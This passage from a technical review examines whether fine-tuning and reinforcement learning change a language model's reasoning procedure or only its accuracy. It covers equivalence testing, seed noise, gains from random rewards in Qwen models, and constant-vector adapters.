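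The adapters barely changed most models' scores. Qwen3-8B averaged 75.2% both before and after training. Three other Qwen models gained between 0.8 and 1.3 points, and DeepSeek-V3.1 gained 2.3. The two GPT-OSS models gained 22.0 and 33.5 points, but they gained at least as much without any fine-tuning when the researchers let them write out their reasoning first (22.8 and 41.0 points). Haj Ahmed and colleagues conclude that training had mostly taught these two models to express existing knowledge in the test's format.

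An adapter with a near-zero effect on accuracy can still change a model's output. After training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct spread its probability more evenly over the four options, with average entropy (a measure of uncertainty) rising by 0.42 bits, but its accuracy rose only 1.3 points. These results don't show that the model's procedure changed, because the researchers compared the probabilities of the digits 1 to 4 straight after the prompt, so the models wrote no working to classify.

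### Equal scores and switched answers

Two methods can have the same accuracy but differ on many problems. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *RCCM*, compared prompts on models without training them. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct answered 88 of 120 problems correctly with an ordinary step-by-step prompt, and also with a prompt asking for a draft of the key steps. But with each prompt, it solved ten problems that it missed with the other. It solved 78 with both and missed 22 with both.

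McNemar's test uses only the answers that switched. If both prompts work equally well, each switched answer is equally likely to have gone either way, like a fair coin toss. The test calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one. A split of ten and ten is even, so it provides no evidence of a difference.

Zhang and Zhang also tried prompting Phi-4 Mini Reasoning to write very terse drafts. The prompt corrected 20 answers and made five correct ones wrong, raising the number of correct answers from 83 to 98. A fair coin tossed 25 times gives a split that uneven only about 0.4% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

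A test that finds no difference hasn't shown that there is none. Suppose that c answers improve and b get worse on n problems. The change in accuracy is (c − b)/n, and its standard error, which measures the uncertainty from having used only these problems, is

√(b + c − (c − b)²/n) / n

For the two prompts with 88 correct answers each, the standard error of the difference is √20/120, or 3.7 points. The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of zero, or about −7 to +7 points. The key-step prompt could be several points better or worse than the other, and this test would probably not have detected it.

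Comparing scores on the same problems narrows the interval because it removes the uncertainty that comes from one group of problems being easier than the other. If these scores had come from two separate groups of 120 problems, the interval would be about ±11 points. The remaining uncertainty depends on how many answers switch between right and wrong.

The same problem affects compressed models, which store their weights with fewer bits to save memory. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons between such models and their originals. In 145 of them, the two models had the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different problems right. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original. In no case had the researchers stated in advance how large a difference they would accept as equivalent.

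### Testing for equality

For an equivalence test, the experimenter chooses a margin m at the start, such as 2 percentage points, and runs two one-sided tests. One tests whether the data rule out a loss of m or more, and the other tests whether they rule out a gain of m or more. If both are ruled out at the 5% level, the experimenter can conclude that the difference lies within the margin. This gives the same result as checking whether a 90% confidence interval for the difference fits entirely between −m and +m.

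The 90% interval for the difference between the two prompts is about ±6 points, so they fail an equivalence test with a margin of 2 points. However, 120 problems are too few to tell whether the prompts actually differ by more than that.

The number of problems required follows from the share of answers that switch, p:

n = p × ((1.645 + z)/m)²

The figure 1.645 comes from the 5% level of each test, and z depends on the power, which is the chance of demonstrating equality when the true difference is zero. At 90% power, the two tests share the 10% risk of failure equally, at 5% each, so z is also 1.645. With 20 of 120 answers switching, p is one sixth. For a margin of 2 percentage points, n = (1/6) × (3.29/0.02)², or about 4,500 problems.

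Halving the margin to 1 point would require four times as many problems, about 18,000. At this rate of switching, GSM8K's 1,319 test problems would be enough for a margin of about 3.7 points. If the true difference is small but not zero, the experiment needs even more problems.

Singh uses a similar formula for 80% power, with z = 0.84, which would require only about 2,600 problems here. But with that value, each of the two tests has a 20% chance of failing, so when the true difference is zero, both will succeed only about 60% of the time. Singh's published requirements are therefore too low for the stated power.

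In *Shorthand for Thought*, Zhao, Land and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models new tokens that each stand for a common phrase, such as "The answer is", and trained the models to use them. They trained a few whole layers in their main experiments and used LoRA only in a side comparison. The new tokens shortened the reasoning by 8.1% on average. They also tested whether the trained models' accuracy was equivalent to that of their base models, within a margin of ±2 points. Three of 15 comparisons showed equivalence. Eleven were inconclusive, mostly on sets of 30 competition problems, where a single problem is worth 3.3 points.

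In the remaining comparison, which failed the test, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B fell from 78.1% to 74.8% on a set of 500 maths problems. A control model trained on the same data without the new tokens fell to 75.2%, so most of the loss probably came from the fine-tuning itself. The average over all five benchmarks would have hidden this loss, because it changed by less than one point for each of the three models.

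### Differences between training runs

Seed noise adds to the sampling error discussed so far, which comes from testing on one set of problems rather than another. The random seed sets the starting values in the adapter's matrix A and the order of the training data, so two runs of the same recipe with different seeds produce different models. Adding test problems measures each model more precisely but doesn't reduce the differences between models.

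Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one Qwen configuration three times, changing only the seed. The runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst runs was larger than any effect of training data or recipe they had measured. They had to withdraw or correct five conclusions they had already written down.

The change in reasoning varied much less between runs than accuracy did. The median share of Greek letters was 100% in all three runs, and the average trace length ranged from 132 to 152 words. The similar lengths are better evidence of stability, because the Greek share was at its maximum and had little room to vary. The low-scoring run left out the requested answer line on 41% of problems, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two, so some of the variation in accuracy between seeds may come from how well each run learned the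 answer format.

To compare two training recipes, an experimenter needs several runs of each. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give the usual formula for the number of seeds per recipe:

n ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ/Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the difference to detect. The two constants correspond to a 5% significance level and 90% power, and the factor of 2 appears because both recipes' results vary between seeds. With σ = 4.4 and Δ = 6.3 points, the formula gives 10.2, so each recipe needs about 11 seeds. Detecting a difference of 3.2 points would take about 40 seeds per recipe.

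Even these numbers are uncertain, because three runs give only a rough estimate of σ, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7 points. If σ is at the lower end, three seeds per recipe would be enough to detect a 6.3-point difference, but at the upper end about 400 seeds per recipe would be needed.

One difference between Qwen versions did hold up. Across 15 versions, the six trained only on reasoning examples averaged 73.6, and the nine that were later trained on the other half of the data as well averaged 66.7. Fewer than one in a thousand random regroupings of the versions would produce a difference that large. However, the training data also changed during the project, which weakens the comparison somewhat.

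Other LoRA experiments have found much less seed noise, so 4.4 points is not a general figure for LoRA. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.9 to 1.6 points over three seeds on four tasks with a small Qwen model. *AQLoRA* (2026), which used LoRA on compressed models, reports a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that mixture-of-experts models may be more sensitive to the seed because the starting values can affect which experts receive training, but they did not also test an ordinary model.

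Training settings also affect how LoRA compares with full fine-tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared the two methods for detecting unsafe prompts, using 15 seeds for each. In the main comparison, their standard deviations differed by a factor of five, and ten LoRA runs scored below the worst full fine-tuning run. With different learning rates, every LoRA run scored within one point of the median for full fine-tuning.

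The *AQLoRA* experiments also show that three runs can give a misleading estimate of variance. On a small model called phi-1.5, one method's variance appeared to be 71 times the other's after three runs, but the ratio was 1.2 with six runs each. Repeating a run with the same seed produced as much variation as changing the seed, because the graphics cards did not perform the calculations identically each time.

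An experimenter who considers only sampling error can mistake seed noise for a real effect. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a LoRA-trained model seemed to improve steadily with more training data, by the equivalent of 14 of the 1,000 test items. The 95% interval for the gain from one of the increases in data excluded zero. The researchers then retrained the model at all four data sizes with three new seeds, and the average scores differed by only one test item.

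### Which cases show unchanged accuracy

To check whether one particular adapter changed a model's accuracy, it is enough to compare the adapted model with its base, and only sampling error matters. A claim that a training recipe leaves accuracy unchanged has to hold across seeds, so seed noise matters too. The table covers individual trained models and uses the same ±2-point margin as Singh and as Zhao and colleagues.

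| Case | Change in how the model works | Accuracy within ±2 points? |
|---|---|---|
| Greek reasoning, version tied with its base at 72.9% | Greek working, far shorter | Not shown |
| Greek reasoning, released Qwen model | Greek working, shorter | No, 6.9 points lower |
| Written strategies | Tidier and more consistent | Not shown, slightly lower |
| Arabic training, Qwen3-8B | Not observed | Yes |
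| Imitation of ChatGPT | Style and persona | Not tested |
| New tokens for common phrases | Same reasoning in fewer tokens | Yes in 3 of 15 comparisons |

The best evidence of unchanged accuracy comes from Qwen3-8B in the Arabic study. Of its 600 answers, seven improved and seven got worse, and Haj Ahmed and colleagues give a 95% interval of ±1.2 points. Their calculation treats the answers as independent, although they come from the same 100 questions translated into six languages. But even if the changed answers were concentrated on as few questions as possible, the 90% interval would widen only to about ±1.6, so the model passes. However, this result comes from a single training run, and there is no evidence that the model's procedure changed.

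The Greek study leaves no doubt that the procedure changed, but its evidence that accuracy stayed the same is weaker. The tie at 72.9% would pass the test only if fewer than about 15% of the 1,000 answers had switched, which seems unlikely for a model that now reasons in a different language and has cut its working to a seventh of the length. Even two compressed versions of the same model disagreed on 17.7% of GSM8K problems in Singh's experiments.

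The comparison of 76.5 with 77.2 is even weaker evidence because it uses the best of 15 versions, and luck usually inflates the best of many noisy scores. The six versions trained only on reasoning averaged 3.6 points below the base. If they vary as much as the three seeds did, the uncertainty on that average is about ±4 points, so the true loss could be zero or substantial.

The released Qwen model lost 6.9 points of accuracy on this benchmark. Even if 30% of its answers had switched, the 95% interval on that drop would be only about ±1.5 points. But the drop comes from one run, and other runs of the same recipe might have lost much less, so Kirouane and Petrocheilos attribute the drop to this model and not to the recipe.

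None of these cases shows both a clear change of procedure and accuracy that stayed within 2 points. The Greek recipe could, but only with many more training runs. Because the base model is fixed, only the fine-tuned model's accuracy varies between seeds. Showing with 90% power that the two models' accuracies are equal to within a margin m takes (3.29 × σ/m)² runs, where σ is the standard deviation across seeds. With a standard deviation of 4.4 points and a margin of 2, that is 53 runs. If the true standard deviation were 1.6 points, as in the noisiest of the four tasks with the small Qwen model, seven runs would be enough.

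## When a change of procedure raises the score

A selection gain raises a model's score even though the model doesn't carry out any procedure better than before. Krishnamurthy and colleagues designed a task that helps separate this effect from real improvement. The two are harder to separate on ordinary maths problems, where researchers still disagree about why some models improved when their answers received random rewards.

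### Forward and backward solutions in symbol arithmetic

Krishnamurthy and colleagues used arithmetic in a finite field, a set of numbers whose sums, differences, products and quotients all belong to the same set. Their main field has 11 members, the numbers 0 to 10, and its arithmetic wraps around at 11. In each problem, they also replaced these numbers with symbols in a random order. They chose this unfamiliar notation so that the model would rely less on maths it had already learned and more on the methods they taught it.

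In one problem, e10 stands for 7, e2 for 3, e8 for 10 and e5 for 4. The model has to start with e10, add e2, add e8 and multiply by e5. Working forwards, it calculates 7 + 3 = 10, then 10 + 10 = 20, which wraps around to 9, and then 9 × 4 = 36, which wraps around to 3, so the answer is e2. Working backwards gives the same answer but takes more work, because the model has to call the unknown result x, undo the three steps to get 3x + 9 = 7, and solve that equation.

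The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with rank-64 LoRA adapters on 2,048 worked solutions to problems with two to five steps. They trained the forward model only on forward solutions and the backward model only on backward ones. For the mixed model, they randomly chose one of the two methods for each problem. They then trained all three models with reinforcement learning, again using LoRA, on 1,024 harder problems with six to nine steps. The reward depended only on the final answer. They ran the whole procedure with three seeds.

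After supervised training, all three models solved about 80% of new two-to-five-step problems. The forward model was nearly perfect only on evaluation problems, which give the starting number, and the backward model only on inversion problems, where the model must find it. The mixed model picked the method unsuited to the problem half the time on both types.

During reinforcement learning, the mixed model's score on problems with six to nine steps rose from 47.0% to 95.7%, while the forward model levelled off near 60% and the backward model near 50%. Sorting the mixed model's solutions by method with a simple program showed that the model had learned to work forwards on evaluation problems and backwards on inversion problems.

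| Model and problem type (six to nine steps) | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning on 2–5 steps | After reinforcement learning on 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, evaluation | 97.1% | 91.7% | 99.3% |
| Forward, inversion | 10.7% | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Backward, evaluation | 11.9% | 10.1% | 11.6% |
| Backward, inversion | 38.9% | 25.6% | 96.0% |
| Mixed, evaluation | 64.3% | 91.5% | 97.1% |
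| Mixed, inversion | 27.1% | 32.2% | 94.1% |

The single-method models levelled off because the unsuitable method hardly works on long problems. Reinforcement learning made each model nearly perfect on the type of problem that suited its method but left it at 11% to 12% on the other type, close to the 9.1% expected from guessing randomly among 11 symbols.

Most of the gap between the forward model's 60% and the backward model's 50% comes from the mix of problems in the test. The published scores imply that about 53.5% of the test problems were evaluation problems, which favoured the forward model. On an evenly split test, the forward model would have scored about 55% and the backward model about 54%.

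### How much of the gain was better execution

The mixed model's gain on evaluation problems required only better choices. The forward model could already solve 97.1% of them before reinforcement learning, and the mixed model also finished at 97.1%.

On inversion problems, though, a change of method cannot explain the whole gain. Before reinforcement learning, the backward model solved only 38.9% of the long ones. If the mixed model worked backwards equally well, choosing that method every time would have raised its accuracy from 27.1% to about 39%. It reached 94.1%, so it must also have become better at working backwards. The backward model had no other method to switch to and still improved from 38.9% to 96.0%, so its gain came from carrying out the same method better.

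If the single-method models' success rates also apply to the mixed model, the formula for accuracy implies that selection contributed about 36 points on the whole test and execution about 19. This split is only approximate, because the same estimates predict a starting score of 41%, somewhat below the actual 47%. The researchers also think selection contributed more. Selection also improved faster than execution. The model had matched methods to problems within about 40 training steps, while its success rates kept rising long afterwards.

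The execution gain required harder training problems. When the researchers ran reinforcement learning on problems of only two to five steps, the mixed model still learned to choose, and its accuracy on long evaluation problems rose from 64.3% to 91.5%. But it improved by only 5 points on long inversion problems, and both single-method models got slightly worse. One likely reason is that the backward model already solved nearly every short inversion problem. The model learns nothing from a problem when all eight attempts at it succeed.

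Changing the mix of training problems also changed how often the model used each method. When 75% or 90% of the training problems were evaluation problems, forward solutions rose to about that share of the model's output. The model was using forward reasoning on the problems that suited it, but someone who saw only the output might conclude that training had strengthened forward reasoning in particular. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may make backtracking more common in reasoning models for a similar reason.

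The main result also held in a field with 13 members and on problems with up to 15 steps, but it depended on the training settings. With a learning rate five times higher, the mixed model finished with only 51% to 54% of its answers correct in three of four tests, compared with 96% to 98% at the normal rate.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always find the best procedure. Krishnamurthy and colleagues contrast their result with *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025). In that study, models whose pretraining data contained several output formats consistently converged on one, which was not always the most accurate. In another study they cite, by Tsilivis and colleagues (2025), models did converge on the most accurate of several strategies. Suppose a model uses two formats equally often, with success rates of 70% and 50%. If its skill with each format stays the same, its score rises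 from 60% to 70% when it converges on the better format and falls to 50% when it converges on the worse one.

### Gains from random rewards

In the finite-field task, the researchers knew which methods the model had learned. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) had no such control over Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba had trained specially for mathematics. In *Spurious Rewards*, they trained it further by reinforcement learning and gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability. They don't mention LoRA and probably trained all the weights.

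Random rewards raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, by 21.4 percentage points from a starting score of 49.4%. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, rewarding answers that matched a wrong label raised it by 24.1, and rewarding any answer in the requested box raised it by 13.8. Llama models from Meta and OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI mostly gained little from random or incorrect rewards, and some got worse.

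Random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so the improvement must have come from something already in the model. Shao and colleagues' main candidate is what they call code reasoning, in which the model writes a program and then predicts its output. Before training, 65.0% of the model's answers contained Python code, although the model had no way to run it. In one example it gave the square root of 117 correctly to 14 decimal places.

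Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time. For answers without code, the paper gives both 28.0% and 35.0%, but only the lower figure is consistent with the overall score of 49.4%. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers containing code to 95.6%. If both success rates had stayed the same, that shift would have raised accuracy by about 10 points, roughly half of the actual gain.

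This estimate could be misleading because the model was free to use code or not. Shao and colleagues therefore made the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", much as psychologists assign a strategy in no-choice conditions. Adding this sentence to the prompt raised accuracy to 64.4%, reproducing 15.0 of the 21.4 points.

They also sorted the problems by how the model solved them before training and after 150 steps. Their percentages give the following counts.

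| Method before → after | Random rewards: problems | Change in correct answers | Correct rewards: problems | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code → code | 268 | −9 | 165 | +14 |
| Code → words | 57 | +7 | 160 | +32 |
| Words → code | 142 | +64 | 72 | +36 |
| Words → words | 33 | +16 | 103 | +62 |
| All | 500 | +78 | 500 | +144 |

With random rewards, 64 of the 78 extra correct answers came from problems on which the model switched from words to code. On problems where it used code both times, it did slightly worse than before. This pattern is consistent with a selection gain.

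With correct rewards, by contrast, more than half of the extra correct answers came from problems on which the model kept the same method, usually reasoning in words rather than code. The share of answers with code rose at first, then fell as the model's solutions in words improved. Correct rewards therefore probably produced an execution gain as well. However, "words" covers many methods, and some of the improvement may come from choosing better among them.

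### Does code explain the difference between models?

If the gain comes from selection, writing more code should help only models that write it well. Shao and colleagues found that the Python sentence cut accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2% for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, and from 41.6% to 22.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model. Qwen2.5-7B already used code in 92.2% of its answers, but those answers were right less often (39.9%) than its answers without code (61.5%). When training improved this model, almost all the gain came from problems on which it stopped using code.

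The researchers also tried rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B for any answer containing the word "python", correct or not. Within 20 steps more than 99% of its answers contained code, and its accuracy rose at least as much as with the prompt. The same kind of reward can greatly reduce accuracy when including the word doesn't lead the model to use a better method. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic rewards, describes arithmetic experiments in which a faulty checker accepted any answer containing "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker.

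But code can't be the whole explanation. When Shao and colleagues rewarded only answers without Python, the reward for boxed answers stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the reward for wrong labels raised its MATH-500 score as much as before. They suggest that training also encouraged the model in other useful habits, such as repeating itself less.

Shao and colleagues attribute the increase in code under random rewards to clipping, a safeguard in the training algorithm. The algorithm makes several updates from each batch of attempts. Once these updates have raised a token's probability by more than 20%, further rewards for that token have no effect. The same is true of penalties once the probability has fallen by more than 20%.

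With random rewards, the upward and downward pushes on a token's probability cancel on average between these limits. Only penalties count above the upper limit, so the net push there is downward, and only rewards count below the lower limit, so the net push there is upward. A token with a probability of 85% can never reach its upper limit of 102%, so the net push on it is never downward, while a token with a probability of 2% passes its upper limit at 2.4%. Clipping therefore favours whatever the model already tends to write, which in this case was code.

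Random rewards produced no reliable gain when clipping was switched off. But some of those runs still reached high accuracy by chance, so clipping isn't necessary for an individual run to improve. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) also calculate that clipping's effect is too weak to serve as a learning signal. In their account, clipping makes a model's output less varied, which may or may not raise its accuracy. In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues kept the clipping explanation and concluded that gains from random rewards can arise without "genuine capability improvements".

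### Memorised problems and low starting scores

A rival explanation is that the Qwen models had already been trained on the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, the Qwen model completed none and answered 2.0% correctly.

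This is strong evidence that MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's training data, but it doesn't show that memory caused the gain from random rewards. To test that, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps, such as long expressions with fractions and powers. They gave partial credit for close answers because the correct ones had many decimal places. Training with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B until it scored higher than the original model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards gave only small and unstable improvements, which faded on the longer problems.

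Wu and colleagues conclude that memorisation explains the gain on MATH-500, but the code explanation also fits their result. Random rewards can produce a selection gain only if the model has a better procedure that it underuses, and it may have no such procedure for evaluating a long expression. The result is clearer evidence against the idea that a model strong in maths will benefit from random rewards on any maths task.

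The two explanations may also overlap. Some of Qwen's answers to incomplete problems contained valid Python, so when the model switched to code, it may partly have been reproducing memorised solutions. Shao and colleagues report that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which counts against this. But it stopped using code when they reworded the problems, so the habit seems tied to familiar text. Forcing the model to use Python on entirely new problems would help separate the two explanations.

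Results on competition problems are weak evidence for memory. On the 2024 edition of AIME, an American school competition, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points. On the 2025 edition, written after the model's training data was collected, rewards other than correct ones changed its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each edition has only 30 problems, so a few problems could account for much of the difference.

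In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of memorisation inside the trained model. During training with incorrect rewards, Qwen assigned increasingly high probability to the correct MATH-500 answers but lower probability to the full text, including the question. Llama and OLMo assigned lower probability to both. Yan and colleagues also copied internal activations from the trained model into the base model and traced the recovered accuracy mainly to feed-forward blocks around layers 18 to 20.

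An important weakness in their evidence is that, for the internal tests, they counted a problem as memorised if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A problem that the model solved by switching to code would also meet this criterion. The internal changes they found may therefore reflect whatever produced the gain, whether or not that was memorisation.

Part of the gain may also come from an unfairly low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the standard chat format sharply reduced the base Qwen models' accuracy, because those models had never been trained on it. Without the format, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much better before reinforcement learning, and most of the apparent gain from that training only brought it back to that level. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post to Shao and colleagues' paper, reports that without any training, a prompt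 with irrelevant text raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, almost as much as training with random rewards did.

### Model strength and lucky runs

Chen and colleagues reject the view that only models with memorised answers benefit, and report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models too. They attribute the gains to model strength, arguing that random rewards do less harm to a model that is usually right because it produces few wrong answers that could earn a reward by chance. This is a better explanation of why a strong model would lose little than of why it would gain. Their Llama results also conflict with those of Shao and of Wu, and they cite Oertell and colleagues (2025), who found no consistent improvement from random rewards.

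Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested the memorisation and strength explanations on synthetic problems. They used two versions of OLMo-2-7B saved during its original training. The first, from the end of general pretraining, solved 2.5% of the problems. The second, trained on 5 billion more tokens from a mixture that included more task-focused data, solved 13.5%.

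The researchers trained LoRA adapters for both versions on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, and repeated this 16 times. When trained on answers from the earlier version, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later version gained 4.5. When trained on answers from the later version, they gained 2.9 and 13.7 points respectively. Both versions learned from the same answers, so answer quality can't explain why the later version gained more in both cases. But the later version was also the stronger model, so strength could still matter in some other way.

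In another test, they replaced the question in each training prompt with random tokens. One model rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in its best run when the prompt still included the instruction to solve a maths problem and show its reasoning. When the whole prompt was random, it never scored above 23%. Even with no problem to solve, the instruction was apparently enough to bring out useful behaviour that training could strengthen. Memory of specific test answers is unlikely to explain the gain.

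The best runs are far from typical, though. When the later version learned from the earlier one's answers, its best run reached 80.0%, while the average was 18.0%. Choosing the best run also requires checking which answers are correct, which adds information that the random rewards lacked. But a choice among 16 runs provides at most four bits, far too little to teach a model arithmetic. The 80% run therefore suggests that the model was already close to solving these problems.

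In other experiments, rewards unrelated to correctness gave no benefit. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 even when the researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. When they reversed them for half, so that the rewards favoured neither right nor wrong answers overall, training had no useful effect.

No single explanation covers all these results. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the switch to code has the most direct support, because prompting for code reproduces most of the gain. Memorisation and the low starting score probably contributed too. Gains on the synthetic problems show that memorised test answers aren't necessary. The random rewards contained no information about how to solve a problem in any of these cases, so the results are much better evidence of abilities the model already had than of new ones.

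### Learning when to use a reasoning step

So far, "procedure" has meant the method for a whole solution. A model can also choose among smaller steps within one, such as checking a result, going back to an earlier point or setting a subgoal. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models trained to reason at length learned these steps or only when to use them. It compares nine such "thinking models" with their base models. All were complete released models, not LoRA adapters.

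The researchers grouped the sentences in each thinking model's reasoning into between 5 and 15 categories, based on the model's activations. For each category, they then trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that, when added to the base model's hidden state, makes it more likely to take that kind of step. They used these vectors to build a hybrid in which the base model writes the text. At each token, the hybrid compares the base model's prediction with the thinking model's. When the two disagree, the thinking model's activations determine which category's vector to add.

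For the four models trained by reinforcement learning alone, the hybrid closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and thinking models, averaged over three sets of maths problems. It steered only about 5% to 12% of the tokens. For the four models trained by imitating the written reasoning of a stronger model, it closed only 11% of the gap.

The fairest comparison is between three thinking models built from the same base, Qwen2.5-32B. On MATH-500, the base model scored about 61%. The hybrid for the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 81.8%, compared with 95.8% for the thinking model itself. The hybrids for the imitation-trained model and a model trained with both methods scored only 66.4% and 66.3%, although those two thinking models scored higher than the one trained by reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches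 a model when to use steps it can already perform, while imitation also teaches new ones. The results support the paper's claim mainly for reinforcement learning, although its title is more general.

In two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrid's gain depended on both the kind of step and its content. The full hybrid closed about 77% of the gap. Choosing the category at random reduced this to 20–28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones made the hybrid worse than the base model.

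However, the hybrid doesn't test the base model alone. The researchers trained the vectors to reproduce the thinking model's next tokens, so the vectors may carry some of what that model had learned. The thinking model also decides when to intervene throughout each solution. The hybrid can therefore show that the base model can carry out useful steps with help, but not that it could organise them itself.

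Differences in reasoning may also not explain the whole gap. On GSM8K, the 32-billion-weight base model scored 69.5%, slightly below the 7-billion-weight model's 71.5%. This suggests that the larger model scored low partly because of how it answered, and steering may have corrected that too. For the imitation-trained models, Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low recovery could reflect the limits of their vectors instead of new reasoning steps.

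An experiment on backtracking shows why it is hard to separate having a skill from using it at the right time. In *Reasoning finetuning repurposes latent representations*, Ward, Lin and colleagues computed a steering vector from a base model's activations. Adding the vector made the related reasoning model go back and reconsider its work, but didn't have that effect on the base model. The base model already contained a pattern connected with backtracking, but apparently only fine-tuning linked that pattern to the behaviour.

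## What an adapter changes inside the model

If adapters mostly put existing patterns to use, as fine-tuning seems to have done with backtracking, a small one could have a large effect because it only has to redirect calculations that the frozen model already performs. One way to check this is to measure how much an adapter's effect varies from one input to another.

### A constant push and a varying one

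Let z be the list of numbers that enters one of the model's matrices. An adapter adds ΔW·z to that matrix's output, where ΔW is the scaled product of B and A. If μ is the average of z over many inputs, the addition splits exactly into two parts:

ΔW·z = ΔW·μ + ΔW·(z − μ)

The first part, the shared component, is the same for every input. The second, the input-specific component, differs between inputs and averages to zero across them.

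A toy model shows how the shared component alone can change a model's method. Suppose the hidden state has two entries, a switch and a number from the problem. The frozen layers that follow double the number if the switch is positive and add 3 if it is negative. Two inputs produce the states (−1, 4) and (−1, 6), so the model adds 3 and outputs 7 and 9.

Suppose training rewards doubling and produces an update that changes the first entry, the switch, by −2 times its own value plus 0.1 times the second entry. The update adds 2.4 to the switch on one input and 2.6 on the other. The average input is (−1, 5), so the shared component adds 2.5 both times, and the input-specific component adds −0.1 on the first input and +0.1 on the second.

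| What the model adds | Hidden states | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | (−1, 4) and (−1, 6) | 7 and 9 |
| The full update | (1.4, 4) and (1.6, 6) | 8 and 12 |
| Only the shared component | (1.5, 4) and (1.5, 6) | 8 and 12 |
| Only the input-specific component | (−1.1, 4) and (−0.9, 6) | 7 and 9 |

The constant push raises one output by 1 and the other by 3, because the frozen layers compute the doubling. If those layers could only add 3, no constant push would produce 8 and 12. The second entry would have to rise by 1 on one input and by 3 on the other, so the adapter would need an input-specific component.

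### How much of the gain comes from the constant part

*On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) applied this split to rank-8 LoRA adapters on 18 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion weights. Of its 26 benchmarks, 17 were tasks with known answers, such as questions about everyday situations, school science, medicine and law. The other nine were behaviours: four traits, such as answering in French or as a pirate; three simple operations on the input, such as repeating it; an arbitrary cipher; and an arbitrary lookup table.

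The adapters moved the hidden state in almost the same direction whatever the input. On the tasks, the cosine similarity between each input's change and the component shared across inputs averaged 0.91, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. But this is weak evidence about what training did, because an adapter with random weights scored 0.84 on the same measure. Hidden states for different inputs probably have so much in common that almost any fixed matrix turns them into similar outputs.

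When the researchers removed one component at a time, the adapters retained 85% of their accuracy gain on the tasks with only the shared component and 61% without it. The two figures add up to more than 100% because the frozen model can respond to either component alone. In the toy model, for example, any push that makes the switch positive produces doubling, so two different pushes could each be enough.

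The 61% also depends on how the researchers removed the shared component. They estimated it at the last token of the prompt but subtracted it at every token, including tokens where the adapter's average contribution was different. When they estimated it separately for the earlier tokens and subtracted each estimate only where it applied, the adapters kept 84% of their gain. Removing everything along the shared direction left 75%. So on these tasks, the shared component is usually sufficient for most of the gain but not necessary for it. The traits depended on it more. The shared component alone kept 88% of their gain, and removing it left 33%.

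The adapters mattered most while the model read the prompt. On five of the behaviours and the GSM8K problems, an adapter active only during reading kept 83% of its gain, while one active only during writing kept 12%. The reading phase includes the calculation that chooses the first word of the answer. An adapter can therefore set the direction of the answer at the start, and the frozen weights can generate the rest without it.

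Gröger and colleagues then trained the constant part directly. Their constant-vector adapter has one vector per layer, which the model adds to its hidden state at every token of every input. Averaged over the 17 tasks, the 18 models scored 0.746 with constant vectors, 0.745 with rank-8 LoRA and 0.620 with no adapter. The 95% interval for the difference between the two adapters runs from −0.07 to +0.18 percentage points, so on average they were about equally accurate. Full fine-tuning scored 0.718, perhaps because the training schedule was too short for it.

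The two kinds of adapter also solved mostly the same problems. Of the problems that one newly solved, the other solved 82%, compared with the 51% expected if each adapter's new successes were a random sample of the base model's failures. Two LoRA runs with different seeds also overlapped by 82%.

Gröger and colleagues conclude that the base model already has the abilities these tasks require, and that adaptation gets the model to use them. A constant vector is the same for every question, so the frozen model must compute every difference between its answers to two questions. But the conclusion also depends on why the base models scored lower, and on how much new information a constant vector can hold.

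### How much of the gain is answer format

The adapters helped far more on some tasks than on others, as five of the 17 show.

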